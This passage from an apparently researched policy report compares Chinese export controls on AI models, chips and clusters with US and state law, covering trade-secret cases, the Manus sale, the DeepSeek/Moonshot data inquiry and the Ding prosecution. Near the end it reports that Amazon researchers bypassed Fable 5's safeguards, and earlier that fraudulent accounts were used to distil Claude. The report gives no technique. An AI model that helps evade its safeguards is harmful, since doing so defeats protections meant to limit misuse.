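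The ranking test is the least predictable. The note does not seem to specify a single set of evaluations, and a model's rank can change between the signing of a contract and the delivery of the technology. An unreleased model has no public ranking, so officials would have to judge the models a developer most wants to keep secret by the size and training figures, which they could usually get only from the company.

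*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, applies the thresholds to real models. It puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 would clearly need a licence, because it is closed. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so the published versions of the other three would be exempt. These are the magazine's classifications, and MOFCOM has not named any model.

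#### Agents, chips and clusters

An agent system would be restricted if it meets any one of three tests, which 荣智慧 sets out:

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 steps | At least 80% accuracy in splitting, 90% success on the steps |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents at once | No more than twice a single agent's time, at least 85% consistency |
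| Tool use | At least 200 outside tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing tools and 90% success in combining three or more |

A mediocre agent could pass the planning test. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90% of the time and one failure ruins the task, the agent finishes only about 12% of its tasks (0.9 to the power of 20). 荣智慧 expects office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai to be affected if their makers transfer them abroad. A separate test covers systems that make fast decisions in complex settings, such as those that beat more than 90% of people at strategy games. It is aimed at military uses but could also cover the software behind game-playing AI.

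The draft would also restrict designs for AI processors made at 14 nanometres or below, advanced packaging and some memory-chip designs. Companies could still export finished chips freely. For clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, the draft would restrict the technology for connecting chips, scheduling their communication, combining different chips and keeping a training run going when parts fail. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete data centre of this size to a Gulf state.

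The cluster entries cover know-how that companies rarely publish in full, such as how to keep thousands of chips working for months. A rival can't learn this from a model's weights, and one with a similar budget may value it more than the weights.

### The registration rule already in force

Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register on MOFCOM's online system before certain exports of technologies in the draft. Exports that had begun but were not complete on that date count too. Under the notice, a company must register when:

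- it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property
- it licenses technology in China for use abroad
- the owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign party
- MOFCOM requires it in some other case

To register, the company names both parties, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. Token Runner stresses that registration is not a licence. The notice sets no waiting period and gives officials no explicit power to refuse. As worded, it would let a company register and then export a technology that the draft would ban. In practice, MOFCOM would have advance warning and could use other laws or put pressure on the company.

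DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, were the first companies publicly known to register. 玉渊谭天, a CCTV-linked account, reported on 22 October that both had registered and had then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The next day, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered for the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The evidence for DeepSeek's registration is weaker because it rests on the 玉渊谭天 report.

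DeepSeek and MiniMax had only filed information under a rule less than a week old, but English headlines overstated this. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) describes a clearance, and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes an "approval", though it notes that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models. The registrations suggest that the industry treats an open release as an export, probably because an open licence lets people abroad use the technology.

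The consultation closed on 15 November. As of early December 2026, the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue, a revised draft or a summary of the comments. They took about a year to finalise the December 2023 revision after publishing the draft, and a little over six months for the July 2025 revision, so the temporary rule could last well into 2027. According to 玉渊谭天, the lawyers involved mainly want clearer instructions on how to apply the new rules.

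### One model, five ways out

The 2.5-trillion-parameter model from the earlier calculation is unreleased, its developer is Chinese, and it was trained without core data or important data.

| Route | Temporary rule, in force | Draft catalogue, if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it online | Apparently no registration | Outside the controls |
| The developer posts the weights for anyone to download | Register first | Automatic licence, then no control |
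| The developer runs it on its own servers abroad | Register if a foreign company gets a licence or ownership | Licence, possibly automatic |
| A foreign buyer gets a private copy | Register first | Full licence |
| Someone steals the weights | No effect on the thief | No effect on an outside hacker |

**Online access** would stay unrestricted because customers see only the model's answers. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes MOFCOM's spokesperson as saying that the controls don't cover programming interfaces, apps, websites, online software or lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Allowing online access protects sales but also lets foreign competitors distil the model from its answers.

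An open model needs some form of permission only when its developer first posts it for download. That release counts as an export because the model was not public before. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models that companies have already opened are outside the controls, and future open releases can get automatic licences. Under Chinese trade law, officials must normally grant an automatic licence to anyone who applies properly, and the process mainly helps them keep track of exports. MOFCOM says such exports could "basically" go ahead as soon as the company reports them.

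**Servers abroad** are harder to classify. A company with customers in Europe may want to run the model on servers there, which means copying about 2.5 terabytes of weights out of China if each parameter takes one byte. That copy is an export, even though the customers' access is unrestricted. MOFCOM's spokesperson said an automatic licence could be available where the risk is "relatively controllable", for example on the company's own cloud. It is unclear whether space rented from Amazon would count as its own. The temporary rule may not cover the copy if the Chinese company keeps ownership and runs the servers itself, because none of the three specific triggers fits.

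A foreign buyer who wants a private copy would have to go through the full procedure, with two reviews and a wait of up to 45 working days. Buying the developer instead of the model could avoid this, but a change of control already triggers registration.

Export controls offer limited protection against **theft** because the catalogue relies on exporters to ask for permission, which a thief won't do. If a foreign hacker copies the weights, neither the hacker nor the developer has exported anything under a contract. An insider who sells the file to a foreign company faces greater legal risk, because prosecutors could add a charge of unlicensed export to the offence of supplying trade secrets to foreign recipients. MOFCOM could also stop the insider from leaving China.

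If the same developer had built a model with 1.9 trillion parameters that was outside the top ten and below the compute threshold, it would only have to register the contract before sending the weights to a foreign buyer, though the legal position of someone who stole them would be almost the same.

### Undoing the sale of Manus

China did not openly rely on the catalogue in its best-known intervention in an AI sale. A start-up with Chinese founders launched the AI agent Manus in spring 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced it was buying the company, for $2 billion to $2.5 billion according to 荣智慧. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks.

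In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to reverse it. The decision came from the commission's office that reviews foreign investments for security risks. In August Manus announced that the deal was over and that the company was independent again.

荣智慧 names the office behind the order but cites no article of law. The office's powers come from the Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. The Measures cover direct and indirect investments in China that give a foreign investor control of companies in key technologies or important information technology. That would let the office treat the purchase of a Singapore company as an investment in the Chinese business behind it. If a prohibited deal is already complete, the Measures require the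 investor to sell the shares or assets within a set time and restore the earlier situation. Under the Foreign Investment Law a security review decision is final, so the parties had no ordinary appeal.

This use of the law is open to a fair objection, because the founders had moved the company openly and no Chinese authority is known to have blocked the move at the time. The 2025 catalogue did not list agents, so the founders could have believed the technology was free to leave. Chinese critics saw the move as a way of disguising a Chinese company. 荣智慧 cites a Fudan University institute that described it as going abroad by "taking a bath", meaning the company had washed off its origins before selling itself to an American buyer.

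China has since made Manus's route harder to repeat. Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* explains that, since 1 July 2026, new State Council rules on outbound investment have applied technology export controls to transfers made as part of an overseas investment. A start-up that moved its technology to a Singapore subsidiary would now have to check the catalogue first. Since October, the temporary registration rule has also covered a change of control to a foreign party. If the technology is in the draft, officials would therefore learn of a sale before it closed.

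An order to unwind a sale can return shares and code, but it can't remove what Meta's engineers learned while they had access. No public information shows how much they learned. Preventing a transfer of know-how is much more effective than reversing it, which probably explains why the newer rules call for advance notice.

### Can a state guard weights that its companies publish?

The draft appears inconsistent. A developer would need a licence to sell the technology of a 2.5-trillion-parameter model to one foreign bank, but could give the same weights to everyone, including that bank, after a quick filing.

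The official defence is that China controls acts of transfer and that publication serves its interests. Chinese models have gained users abroad through low prices and improving quality. 玉渊谭天 adds that open weights help safety by letting many more institutions look for dangers, since training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer. It contrasts this with American policies that sort countries by how far Washington trusts them. The contrast is overdrawn, because MOFCOM has also promised extra help with technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes.

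A better argument than the official one is that the draft would protect much of what an open release leaves secret, such as cluster software, as well as the weights of closed models and of open models before release. It is consistent for a company to publish an older model while keeping its next one secret, and for a government to help it do both.

The case against the policy is that nobody can recall published weights. Even if the weights of a top-ten model are strategic, foreign armed forces and intelligence services can download them as easily as a student can. The licence for private sales then falls mainly on companies that kept their models closed, such as Baidu with ERNIE 5.0. It also gives companies a reason to publish, because publishing avoids nine weeks of paperwork. More publishing may suit the government, but it leaves more weights open to anyone.

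The conflict is sharper for cyberattack abilities. MOFCOM wants to keep AI that writes malicious code away from hostile groups, but a general model that is good at programming may be able to write such code. It isn't clear whether publishing that model would count as exporting the prohibited technology. If it would, some of China's best open models could become impossible to release, because a prohibited technology can't get any licence. If it wouldn't, anyone could download a model with the ability that the ban is meant to contain.

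The policy is easiest to sustain while American companies are ahead. Publishing a model then gives foreign rivals little they lack, and it attracts users who might not choose a closed Chinese model. If a Chinese company built the world's best model, releasing the weights would give away its lead. MOFCOM would then have much more reason to intervene, and the filing for an open release would give it the opportunity. The automatic licence is a convenience offered in a draft, and the word "basically" leaves room for exceptions.

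## What does the enforcement record show?

There is no public record of a Chinese court or agency punishing anyone for stealing a frontier model's weights. Authorities have acted against people who took smaller models, training code, labelled data and prompts, and against a few who deleted or damaged company data. These cases illustrate how the laws work in practice, but they are a poor guide to how often AI companies lose secrets, because officials choose most of the cases the public sees.

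### How many cases are there?

Chinese courts took on 552,600 new intellectual-property cases in 2025, according to Kangxin's *2025년 중국 법원의 지식재산권 사법 보호 현황 보고서 발표* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Supreme People's Court's figures. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court 2025 Work Report* (2026) reports that courts sentenced 19,000 people for intellectual-property crimes. Both totals combine trade secrets with trademarks and copyright, so they don't show how many cases involved AI or chips. Most Chinese intellectual-property prosecutions have long involved counterfeit goods, and trade-secret convictions are probably a small share.

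Shanghai's market regulator handled 58 trade-secret cases in three years and imposed nearly 5 million yuan in fines, according to GMT8 Press' *In the past three years, the supervisory department in Shanghai has handled* (2026). In 2025 alone, it closed 22 cases and imposed 1.67 million yuan in fines. Most of the cases involved core technologies or key industries, and the infringers were often former employees or business partners.

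Fines averaged about 85,000 yuan a case, below the legal minimum of 100,000 yuan, so some cases must have ended with a reduced fine or none. Fifty-eight cases in three years is very few for a city of Shanghai's size, which fits China IPR's view that companies rarely use this route.

SAMR began a campaign in June 2026 against malicious poaching of staff and the transfer of secrets between companies. It does not seem to have published any results. In its best-known AI case, the local regulator issued the fine in May, before the campaign began.

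### Prompts, training code and a cartoon filter

China IP Law Update's *China's SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected* describes a case that SAMR publicised in August 2026. Sun, a senior algorithm expert, worked for a Hangzhou AI company from 2011 to July 2025 and led work on a model for reviewing material in one industry. In December 2023, while still employed there, he set up a company called Fayuan in his spouse's name. In June 2024 he sent Fayuan's researchers his employer's prompt templates, review rules and data-labelling instructions, and they built a similar model.

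The Hangzhou regulator fined Sun 350,000 yuan (about $49,000) and ordered him to stop. It is handling Fayuan's conduct separately. SAMR calls this China's first trade-secret case over an industry-specific large model. The case matters for other developers because the regulator treated instructions written in ordinary language as trade secrets, whether or not anyone took source code.

Sun sent the files thirteen months before he left, so an exit interview or a rule about returning documents would have come too late. A log of outgoing files might have caught him.

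The courts have gone further than SAMR. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, by the law firm Han Kun (2026), describes a ruling of 25 December 2025 on software that recognises where a user's finger is pointing on a page. The developer had spent seventeen months on the software and built a database of nearly a million labelled images. Its former technology chief then founded a rival, and three core developers joined him. Less than two months after its founding, the new company was supplying a similar function for another firm's learning tablets.

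The defendants said they had started from open-source code and done the work themselves. The Supreme People's Court overturned the lower court's decision and held the company and four individuals jointly liable. It reasoned that such a model needs heavy training on a lot of data, so building one from scratch in two months was implausible. Because the defendants had access to the secrets, they had to prove independent development, but they could not document their training or the lawful source of their data.

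This is a good example of burden shifting working. It would be harder to repeat against a large laboratory, which already has data, chips and half-finished models. A sudden improvement there would not be surprising, so the developer would need other evidence of copying.

The closest Chinese case to a theft of weights concerns a phone filter that turns faces into cartoons. *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of 46 technology cases that Beijing's municipal authorities published in April 2026, lists the judgment as the first binding one in China to protect a model's structure and parameters. One company launched its filter in June 2020, and a competitor launched a very similar one seven weeks later. Experts found that the two models had highly similar structures and parameters, and the pictures they produced had matching flaws.

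The competitor said a contractor had developed its filter independently, but produced no adequate record of that work. The court awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 in costs, against a claim of more than 5 million. It relied on the general ban on unfair competition, not on trade-secret law. The published account does not explain how the competitor got the model. If the filter ran on users' phones, anyone with the app might have been able to extract it without an insider's help.

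Two other disputes help to mark the limits of protection:

- A Shenzhen court held that a particular selection and weighting of published models can be a trade secret, because the owner had found it through extensive testing.
- A Beijing company lost trade-secret protection for 200 hours of speech recordings because it had itself published the download route and training method. It still won 102,300 yuan for unfair competition.

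Most of the other AI cases in the Beijing collection concern misuse of the technology, such as face-swapping fraud and a fake celebrity advertisement, and have little to do with protecting developers.

### Criminal cases

The best-documented trade-secret prosecution in the Beijing collection is about security scanners. Sun, a former head of international business at a scanner company (not known to be related to the Hangzhou engineer), founded a competitor in 2011. Three former technical staff later joined it. Prosecutors accused them of using their old employer's technical secrets and its information about foreign customers, and put the loss at 22.14 million yuan.

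The court sentenced the four to between ten months and five years in prison, suspended some of the sentences, and fined the company. Prosecutors had to work through 748 gigabytes of technical files. They brought charges in January 2022, the trial court ruled in June 2024, and the appeal failed on December 31, 2024. A case about a frontier model could easily take as long.

Chip companies have had more success getting prosecutors involved. According to press reports, a Shanghai court in 2025 convicted 14 people over the theft of Huawei's Wi-Fi chip technology. Most were former Huawei employees who had moved to a start-up called Zunpai, whose founder was sentenced to six years. Theft of chip designs is easier to prosecute in one respect, because investigators can compare the stolen drawings with a finished product, while a training recipe leaves no such product to compare.

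The case in the collection closest to sabotage did not involve AI. A Beijing technology company laid off an IT engineer, Lü, in July 2022. Ten months later he logged in from home with his old administrator account, changed the password, and deleted data and activity logs from a shared server. Recovery cost more than 120,000 yuan.

The police sent Lü's case to prosecutors as damage to a computer system under Article 286. Prosecutors changed the charge to unlawful control under Article 285 because Lü had deleted backup data and logs without stopping the system from working. He received a three-year prison sentence, suspended for five years, and a fine of 30,000 yuan. His family had compensated the company.

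The change of charge probably kept Lü out of prison. At that level of loss, Article 286 carries a sentence of at least five years and Article 285 at least three, and Chinese courts can suspend only sentences of three years or less. The Beijing prosecutors required system failure even for deleted data, so an engineer who deleted a model's stored weights while the cluster kept running could also argue that Article 286 does not apply.

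Lü's old password still worked ten months after his dismissal, although the MLPS standards require operators to remove outdated accounts. Prosecutors sent the company a formal recommendation to improve its security, and it did. The published account of the case mentions no penalty for the company.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

The most prominent known action against frontier developers concerns their users' data. In a report on misuse of its models published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused seven Chinese companies of relaying customers' requests to Claude and harvesting the answers, a form of distillation. On 22 September The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that CAC was investigating two of the seven.

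Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, sets out Anthropic's figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | About 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | Not given |
| Xiaomi | Just over 400,000 | Not given |

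MiniMax and SenseTime were the other two companies named. In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot across 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

CAC summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. As of 22 September, it had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. According to the Israeli news site ynet, the question is how the information reached Claude and whether the companies broke China's data-transfer rules. Some requests came from real users who did not know where their messages were going, and some reportedly touched on military facilities.

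CAC therefore seems to be investigating what left China rather than the copying of Claude's abilities, which was Anthropic's main complaint. This would also explain why Alibaba, by far the largest user on Anthropic's count, is not the focus. One of The Information's reporters wrote that CAC turned to DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report.

If the allegations are true, the companies could face serious consequences. Exporting personal information on more than a million people in a year generally requires a CAC security assessment. The maximum fines for mishandling personal information are far higher than those for neglecting network security. Details of military sites might count as important data or even state secrets. A company can't defend itself by saying the data was only a by-product of training.

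The evidence is still thin. Unnamed sources disclosed the inquiry, and the underlying allegation comes from a competitor that wants to stop distillation. Anthropic can count requests to its own service, but it can't easily tell from a prompt whether a Chinese customer or a company tester wrote it. The two companies' internal records would settle that, and CAC can demand them.

### Espionage

The MSS publicises technology cases, but the known ones concern state bodies, not private AI developers. In October 2025 it accused the US National Security Agency of a long cyberattack on the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. No trial is known to have followed.

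An older case is a better comparison for insider risk. In 2016 state television reported that Huang Yu, a computer technician who had worked at a cryptography institute, had received a death sentence for selling about 150,000 classified documents to a foreign intelligence service. He had lost his job there and was resentful. Huang's material was already classified, so the charge was more straightforward than it would be for an AI company's unclassified weights.

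No publicised MSS case is known to involve a private AI company's weights or training systems. The ministry's 2026 warnings about AI, including the one about relay services, describe methods and risks but name no convicted offender.

### What can the missing cases tell us?

The public cases are spread very unevenly across the kinds of harm:

| Harm | Public case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights | None known | None |
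| Copying of a smaller model's weights | Cartoon filter | 1.6 million yuan, including costs |
| Staff taking training code, data or prompts | Finger recognition, Hangzhou model | Joint liability; 350,000 yuan fine |
| Sabotage of AI training | ByteDance's intern | 500,000 yuan, under appeal in October 2026 |
| Deletion of company data | Lü | Three years, suspended |
| Users' data sent to a foreign developer | DeepSeek and Moonshot | Inquiry open as of 22 September 2026 |
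| Espionage against a private AI developer | None known | None |
| Export of AI technology without a licence | None known | None |

Part of the pattern comes from how cases reach the public. Chinese agencies and courts regularly publish "typical cases" as examples for others to follow. SAMR said it released one batch in February 2026 to show its "firm resolve and remarkable achievements", according to National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Batch of Typical IP Enforcement* (2026). On the same day it released five cases of unfair competition in AI to guide companies, according to China IP Law Update's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases*. An agency with these aims has little reason to publish a rejected complaint or a failed prosecution. Typical cases are therefore good evidence that an authority is willing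 to apply a rule in a certain way, but they are almost useless for estimating success rates.

Judgments give a fuller picture, but many are not online. *Trade Secret Adjudication Trends of the Supreme People's Court IP Tribunal (2025)* (Zhao, 2026) could cover only publicly available rulings. The tribunal stopped accepting new trade-secret cases in 2023 unless they were major, and spent 2025 finishing complex older cases (China IPR, 2026). The official database published a series of these judgments between May 2025 and late January 2026. They mostly concern conduct from years ago, before Chinese companies had frontier models to steal.

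The Hangzhou regulator's fine came almost two years after Sun sent the files, and the scanner prosecution took nearly three years from charge to final ruling. If an engineer stole a Chinese frontier model in 2025, the public might not see a judgment until 2028. The lack of cases so far is therefore weak evidence about the past two years, which matter most for frontier AI.

Companies can also keep incidents quiet. A developer that reports a theft reveals to its customers and investors that its security failed, and a lawsuit may force it to explain the secret in detail. Dismissing the employee is also quicker than reporting the theft or suing. ByteDance's sabotage case became famous only after rumours spread online.

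State security trials are the hardest to observe from outside. Chinese law closes trials that involve state secrets and lets parties request closed hearings in trade secret cases. A conviction for selling model weights to a foreign intelligence service could stay unknown unless the Ministry of State Security chose to publicize it as a warning. The ministry tends to publish such warnings, so a long period without one would be weak evidence that there had been no such convictions.

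The lack of cases is a little more informative about theft between Chinese competitors. A developer would have a strong reason to sue a rival that was making money from its stolen model, and industry gossip would probably reach the press, as it did with ByteDance. So open, commercial use of stolen frontier weights is probably rare in China. Companies also have less reason to steal weights when they can often download a strong Chinese model legally. But private use of a stolen training recipe could be common without producing any cases.

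Some official measures never produce a case. For example, if a ministry refuses a researcher permission to travel, there is no offence to prosecute, and the government may count the result as a success. The Manus sale was an investment matter, so it doesn't show how officials would punish an illegal technology export.

Export enforcement for physical goods is much more visible. Han Kun's *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (2026) reports that a search for dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses) found 238 published penalty decisions in 2025, up from 99 in 2024. One company paid 500,000 yuan for trying to export about 20 tonnes of bismuth without a licence, and another paid 425,000 yuan over a shipment of magnets. Customs officers can stop a container and test its contents, but nobody inspects a file that an engineer uploads to a foreign server. Large models were also not on the technology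 export catalogue in 2025.

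## How do US and EU rules compare with China's?

The United States mostly prosecutes theft, while the EU requires companies to secure their most capable models. China does some of both, and it also controls people in ways the other two do not, most obviously by limiting researchers' travel. On several points, though, Chinese developers face lighter rules than American or European developers do.

### What US law punishes

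Most of the relevant US law is in three federal statutes. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a crime, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue over it in federal court, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covers hacking and damage to computers.

The Economic Espionage Act contains two offences. Section 1832 covers ordinary theft, where someone takes a secret to benefit anyone other than its owner, knowing that this will harm the owner, and carries up to 10 years in prison. Section 1831 covers economic espionage and carries up to 15 years and a fine of up to $5 million. It requires the thief to intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a foreign "instrumentality" (roughly, a body that a foreign government controls), according to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021). The Ninth Circuit's *23.14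 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction for the western states, lists this as the first element that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt. China's equivalent, Article 219-1, applies even if the recipient is an ordinary foreign company.

Section 1831 also forbids altering or destroying a trade secret, so a foreign agent who corrupted the only copy of a model's weights could be guilty of economic espionage without taking anything. Chinese trade-secret law does not cover such an act. Section 1832 forbids the same acts but requires intent to use the secret for someone's economic benefit, so it would rarely apply to an employee who acted out of spite.

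For a developer that wants compensation, the Defend Trade Secrets Act matters more. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* notes that the law allows private suits and lets courts order seizures before trial in some circumstances. An American developer can also use discovery to demand a rival's training logs and internal messages, so it depends much less on shifting the burden of proof than a Chinese developer does. It can claim the thief's unfair gains, and some US courts have included the development costs the thief avoided. For an AI company with no profits to lose, those avoided costs could make up most of the award. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice the damages on top of the original amount. Chinese punitive damages can be higher, but they are calculated from profits.

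Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court also may not stop someone from taking a new job merely because of what they know. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, enforces almost no non-compete clauses, so a researcher there can move to a direct competitor immediately, while the same researcher in China might have to wait two years.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against sabotage. It punishes anyone who knowingly sends a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. This definition covers sabotage that leaves the system running, which is a problem for Chinese law, because a training run that continues but produces a worse model has lost integrity. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison for a first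 offence that causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year or damages ten computers. Loss includes the cost of investigation and repair, so months of debugging should count.

In August 2025 a federal court in Ohio sentenced Davis Lu, a software developer, to four years in prison for sabotaging his employer's systems. He had deleted colleagues' profile files and planted a "kill switch" that locked out users once the company disabled his account. The allegations against Tian Keyu at ByteDance are fairly similar, and Lu's case suggests that an American prosecutor could have charged Tian under this statute.

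The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is much weaker against an insider who copies files. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not exceed authorised access by using permitted access for a bad purpose. An engineer whose job includes reading the weights would not commit a hacking offence by copying them for a rival, so prosecutors would charge trade-secret theft instead.

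### The case of Linwei Ding

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in May 2019, is the best-documented case against an AI insider anywhere. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

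The files he took described Google's custom AI chips, GPU systems, network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They included no model weights. China's draft technology catalogue of October 2026 would restrict much the same know-how for clusters of more than 10,000 chips.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company in China. He told investors he could reproduce Google's AI supercomputer with some changes. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

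A grand jury indicted him in March 2024, and a new indictment in February 2025 expanded the charges to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 after an 11-day trial. Prosecutors argued that he meant to help the Chinese state. Their evidence included his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and his promise to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure.

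On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge thought the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft but did not prove deliberate collusion with Beijing.

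On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each remaining count had carried a maximum of 10 years. Ding was appealing in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

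On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities with business ties to Ding, including his company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and the venture investor MiraclePlus. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the entities' shares or bonds. The article repeats the January espionage verdict but omits that the judge had overturned it two months earlier.

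Chinese law could punish the reverse of this case much more harshly. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company had copied its files for his own start-up in California, and the court put the loss at $190,000 (about 1.3 million yuan). That exceeds the 300,000 yuan threshold in Article 219-1, so he would face at least five years in prison, and prosecutors would not need to prove a link to the US government. The figures are not strictly comparable, because restitution and loss measure different things, but the gap between five years and less than one is large.

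### What California and New York require

No federal statute specifically requires an AI developer to protect its weights. Two states have filled part of the gap.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among the subjects the framework must cover are:

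> cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights

The clause covers unauthorised modification as well as transfer, by both internal and external parties. It therefore applies to an engineer or foreign hacker who steals the weights and to a saboteur who edits them. It also applies before release, when weights most need protection, whereas China's Interim Measures for generative AI mostly do not cover unreleased models.

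SB 53 requires a developer to describe its security approach but sets no minimum standard, so a developer could in principle describe a weak one. The developer can also redact whatever would endanger its cybersecurity or trade secrets, so outsiders may learn little, though it must keep the full version for five years. The law mainly constrains developers by making it illegal to violate their own frameworks or make materially false statements about them. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

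SB 53's reporting rule is even weaker. Theft or alteration of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an American frontier model and nobody got hurt, the law would probably not require the developer to tell anyone. Developers must report qualifying incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or inform a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

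SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees reasonably believe the developer has broken the law and report this to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. This could protect a security engineer who reports that the company ignores its published rules on model weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed a rewritten version in March 2026 that brought it much closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same clause on unreleased weights, but it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the matter, while California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The difference is slight, but it gives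 a regulator a basis for objecting to a vague framework.

New York keeps the death-or-injury condition but cuts the deadline to 72 hours. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. That office could, for example, require more information after an incident, but it probably couldn't classify a theft that kills or injures no one as a critical safety incident, because the statute defines that term.

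### The June 2026 licence order

The most drastic American step involved Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and that share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export licence, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

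Anthropic cut off all users because it could not check their nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency also lost access.

A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. On 30 June the department withdrew all the controls, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence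 requirement.

Anthropic argues that the danger was small. In its tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government's best defense of its actions is that it had to decide within days, and that Mythos 5's hacking abilities were real even if the Fable 5 bypass did not expose them.

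The legal basis looks weaker than the security argument. Commerce relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns named countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. In three opinions published from 2009 to 2014, the department had also concluded that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, though the withdrawal has probably left the court little to decide.

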